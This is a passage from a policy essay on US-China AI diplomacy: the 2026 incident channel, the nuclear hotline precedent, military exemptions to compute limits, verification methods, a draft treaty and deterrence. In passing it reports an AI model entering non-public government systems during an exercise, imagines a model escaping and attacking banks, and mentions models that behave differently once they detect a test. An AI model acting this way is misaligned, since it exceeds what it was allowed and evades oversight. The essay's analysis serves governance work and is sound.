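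The chemical weapons vote took place even though relations with Russia were bad, but its supporters gave up little that they wanted to use. Rivalry is therefore a bigger obstacle when narrowing an exemption would make a state lose some advantage over its rival.

The AI Act's exclusion meets only some of these conditions. Privacy groups have shown they will take cases to the Court of Justice, but they can't challenge uses of AI that are kept secret from them. Governments also see AI as a source of advantage over their rivals, but they never saw the right to leave hazardous waste on a base that way.

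## Which AI agreements could hold between rivals

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The agreement builds on the two presidents' decision in May to start official talks, and it requires very little of either government.

### The September 2026 agreement

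The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange is to take place "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes these plans in nearly identical words, but it calls the technology AI and places the exchange "in" November.

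Neither the United States nor China has defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

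In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the September texts would have left unclear whether Washington had to call Beijing, or how soon. Washington might not have known about it, because the company would probably have found out first.

China's negotiators apparently wanted to settle some of this in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, cites someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side. It describes plans to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, and how quickly to report them. It also argues that failing to report should have consequences, which is the most ambitious demand because the September texts set no penalty for this.

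Staffing was a weakness of the previous attempt, the May 2024 talks in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the American delegation, which was mainly technical experts, and the Chinese one, which included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

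This time the United States and China took up AI within their trade talks, holding a first discussion in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side. Trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, which may sustain the dialogue, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

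It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published a delegation list or a result since.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he limited the agreement to "major" military actions. Only the narrower promise would allow a drone to choose a target by itself in a small engagement. On the same day, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety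 Coordination* (2026)).

### What the nuclear hotline had

Commentators have compared the AI channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The short hotline agreement specified teleprinters, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. Operators tested the line around the clock, and the two governments first used it in a major crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

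The 1963 agreement didn't say what would justify a message. The two sides first agreed in 1971 on a list of events that required one, such as an accidental detonation or unidentified objects on missile-warning screens. A channel can therefore be useful before anyone has defined an incident, but it needs people and equipment at both ends. This makes the missing staff a more serious gap in the AI arrangement than the missing definition.

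Even a working line fails if the other side won't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries promised in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the memorandum is separate from the AI channel.

The other precedent is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check the other's compliance, but the promise may last because no leader has an obvious reason to let software make that decision.

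The Lima statement leaves out a good deal, including AI in early warning. A president could make the final decision to use nuclear weapons after an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommend that the United States and China find red lines both can accept. A limit on AI in early warning would be more useful than the Lima statement, but checking compliance would mean examining some of the most secret systems either country has.

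### From warnings to limits on computing power

Agreements on AI can demand much more than a phone call. In the table, the demands increase from top to bottom.

| Agreement | What the parties must verify | Secrets at risk | Effect of exempting military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Very little, though a missed warning may surface later | Flaws in a model or in the network it entered | Fewer warnings, but the others still help |
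| Shared testing methods | Whether a method works, which each side can check on its own models | What testers look for; hazardous biological or cyber knowledge | Small |
| Limits on particular uses | How armed forces or agencies actually use a system | Command systems and military plans | Empties a limit on weapons, but not one on civilian uses |
| Limits on training or computing power | How many chips exist and what they are doing | Algorithms, customers' data and military projects | Empties the limit |

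An incident channel can work even with exemptions because each warning is useful by itself. If an American company's model escapes and attacks Chinese banks, a call from Washington could stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate American attack, even if Washington would never admit to a similar accident at one of its intelligence agencies. But exemptions would leave out accidents involving military systems, which a rival would most easily mistake for attacks.

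Shared testing demands slightly more, but neither the United States nor China would have to accept a binding limit. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), suggests exchanges on how to assess the risk of losing control of a system and how to test models that behave differently once they detect a test.

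*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares research topics by the risk that cooperation advances harmful capabilities, reveals sensitive information or gives a partner an opportunity to do damage. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable topics. The analysis rests on judgement about each field, because rivals have done too little joint safety research to test it. In biology, for example, rivals share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, but a detailed test of whether a model could help make one may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

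In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that such talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This helps justify the dialogue at home but gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

### Why a military exemption defeats a training limit

Suppose both countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but exempt military projects. The time a site needs to reach the limit is

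t = C/(N × r),

where C is the limit, N the number of chips and r the useful operations each chip performs per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training might make use of 40 percent of that, so r is 4 × 10¹⁴.

A military site with 100,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about 29 days. Elon Musk's company xAI assembled that many in one data centre in 2024. Within a year, the military site could train a model with more than twelve times the permitted computing without breaking the agreement.

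The limit was meant to assure each side that the other wasn't gaining a decisive lead. The exemption allows such a lead in military AI, where a rival would fear it most. It would also give governments a reason to move their best civilian researchers into military projects, so the agreement might speed up military AI. And an exempt project could run undetected for months, which would make cheating more attractive, as in the repeated game described earlier.

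Negotiators could preserve the limit by exempting military sites from some inspections but not from the limit itself. Under the same assumptions, a site needs nearly 8,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in a year. An agreement could let each country run one closed site with, say, 4,000 chips. Inspectors would have to confirm the number and rule out links to other sites, but they wouldn't need to know what the chips were doing. The number of chips allowed would have to be lower for newer, faster chips, and several closed sites could still be used together on one model if they were secretly connected.

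This arrangement would preserve the limit's purpose, which is to keep either side from training a much larger model in secret. It would not stop a military from copying and adapting a civilian model.

### How inspectors could check

Checking compliance with a training limit requires finding the chips and learning what they are used for. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of power, and chip sales leave records. Smaller or hidden sites are harder to find, especially if a country makes its own chips.

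*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do the second task. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of it to see whether the results matched. If a chip's fingerprint didn't appear in any declared training run, inspectors would know that someone had used the chip for something else.

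The same idea could protect secrets if the rerun took place on a computer that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the records matched. Building one is difficult because each side would suspect the other of hiding something in the hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If several methods are used together, a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once. But much of the technology does not yet exist, or no one has seriously tried to break it. The paper also warns that monitoring powers need safeguards against abuse.

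Research on verifying computing power is therefore promising, but governments could not yet rely on it in a treaty between rivals. Even if they could count computing power perfectly, a fixed limit would become weaker every year unless the parties lowered it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

### A complete draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty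 times the 10²⁴ limit to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. By the calculation above, 16 of these chips would need almost five years to perform the banned amount of computation, so the registration threshold leaves a wide margin for hidden clusters and better chips. The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

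The limit applies to governments as well as companies, with no general exemption for military training. This avoids the problem described above, but armed forces would have to prove that their data centres complied, which could expose military secrets.

Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that later advances could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist, and it still doesn't. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*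 (2026)), but he named no limit that China would accept.

### Exemptions with conditions

Between no exemption and an unlimited one, negotiators have several options. Take the closed site with 4,000 chips. An agreement could require the government to do five things:

- name the site on a short list, which it could lengthen only with the other side's consent
- give notice before closing the site to ordinary inspections
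- reopen it after two years unless it formally renews the exemption
- let a small team with security clearances count the chips and measure the power supply, and report only whether the site is within its ceiling
- compensate the other side, for instance by giving up twice as much computing capacity elsewhere

Each condition has a precedent in the cases already described. The EU's arms exemption uses a list, American national emergencies expire unless renewed, and the Biden administration was willing to let countries seek compensation for security tariffs. But renewal became routine for most American emergencies, and EU governments ignored their list's purpose for decades. An expiry date would probably work better if renewal required something from the other side, or at least a new compensation payment.

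Compensation is the condition most likely to restrain use of an exemption, and the hardest to set. Like the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause, it fails if it is too low or too high. Negotiators would have to guess how much each side values a secret site, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate.

An obvious objection to inspections is that great powers will refuse them. The United States kept sole discretion over which nuclear sites to exclude from international inspection, and it rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. China has no experience with intrusive bilateral inspections like those Washington and Moscow carried out on each other's missiles, and Xi's government is unlikely to open military data centres to American inspectors.

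Defenders of conditions can argue that great powers have accepted similar intrusions when they got the same access in return. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year at bases for nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors enter sensitive buildings after the host has covered equipment and removed papers. This argument is only partly convincing, because warheads and chemicals are easier to count than computing operations. But if a government rejects every condition, its rival learns before signing that a limit with an exemption would be worth little.

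### Whether to negotiate now

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation is possible now. Some American specialists agree but want to begin modestly. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", starting with public information about incidents. This approach has the best record so far, since it produced the September agreement. But such talks may achieve little. The 2024 Geneva meeting had only modest outcomes, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

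James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now and prefers standards, principles and guidelines. At the Brookings event where Chan also spoke, he said that the United States and China perceive the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. His objection applies more to limits on training than to warnings, which can help produce the missing data.

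Others expect serious limits only after a disaster. The nuclear hotline followed the Cuban crisis, and stronger nuclear inspections followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Similarly, on a smaller scale, public alarm about the AI incidents of 2026 preceded the September agreement. But a crisis can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called warnings of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media suspected a plot to help America. After a catastrophe, each government might blame the other in the same way. The first catastrophe might also be too large to learn from.

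A third group would begin with allies. Friendly governments can share test results and classified information more safely, and together they control most of the equipment for making advanced chips. They could later offer China access in return for accepting their rules. Pax Silica already provides some of the structure for this, though it coordinates supply chains rather than safety limits. But an alliance cannot limit the rival outside it. If the allies slowed their own training, China could catch up, and if they didn't, their agreement would do little about the race.

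Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose relying on deterrence. They argue that a state that saw a rival nearing a dominant lead in AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try for such a lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and clarifying how each side would escalate.

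Deterrence has one advantage over a treaty in that no clause can exempt a military project from it. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that it would be stable. Nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A cyberattack would be less dangerous, but a developer with copies of its model elsewhere might lose only a few weeks.

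The threat also depends on knowing what the other side is training. Spies would have to gather much of the information that inspectors would collect under a treaty, and a government accused of crossing the line would have no agreed way to show that the spies were wrong.
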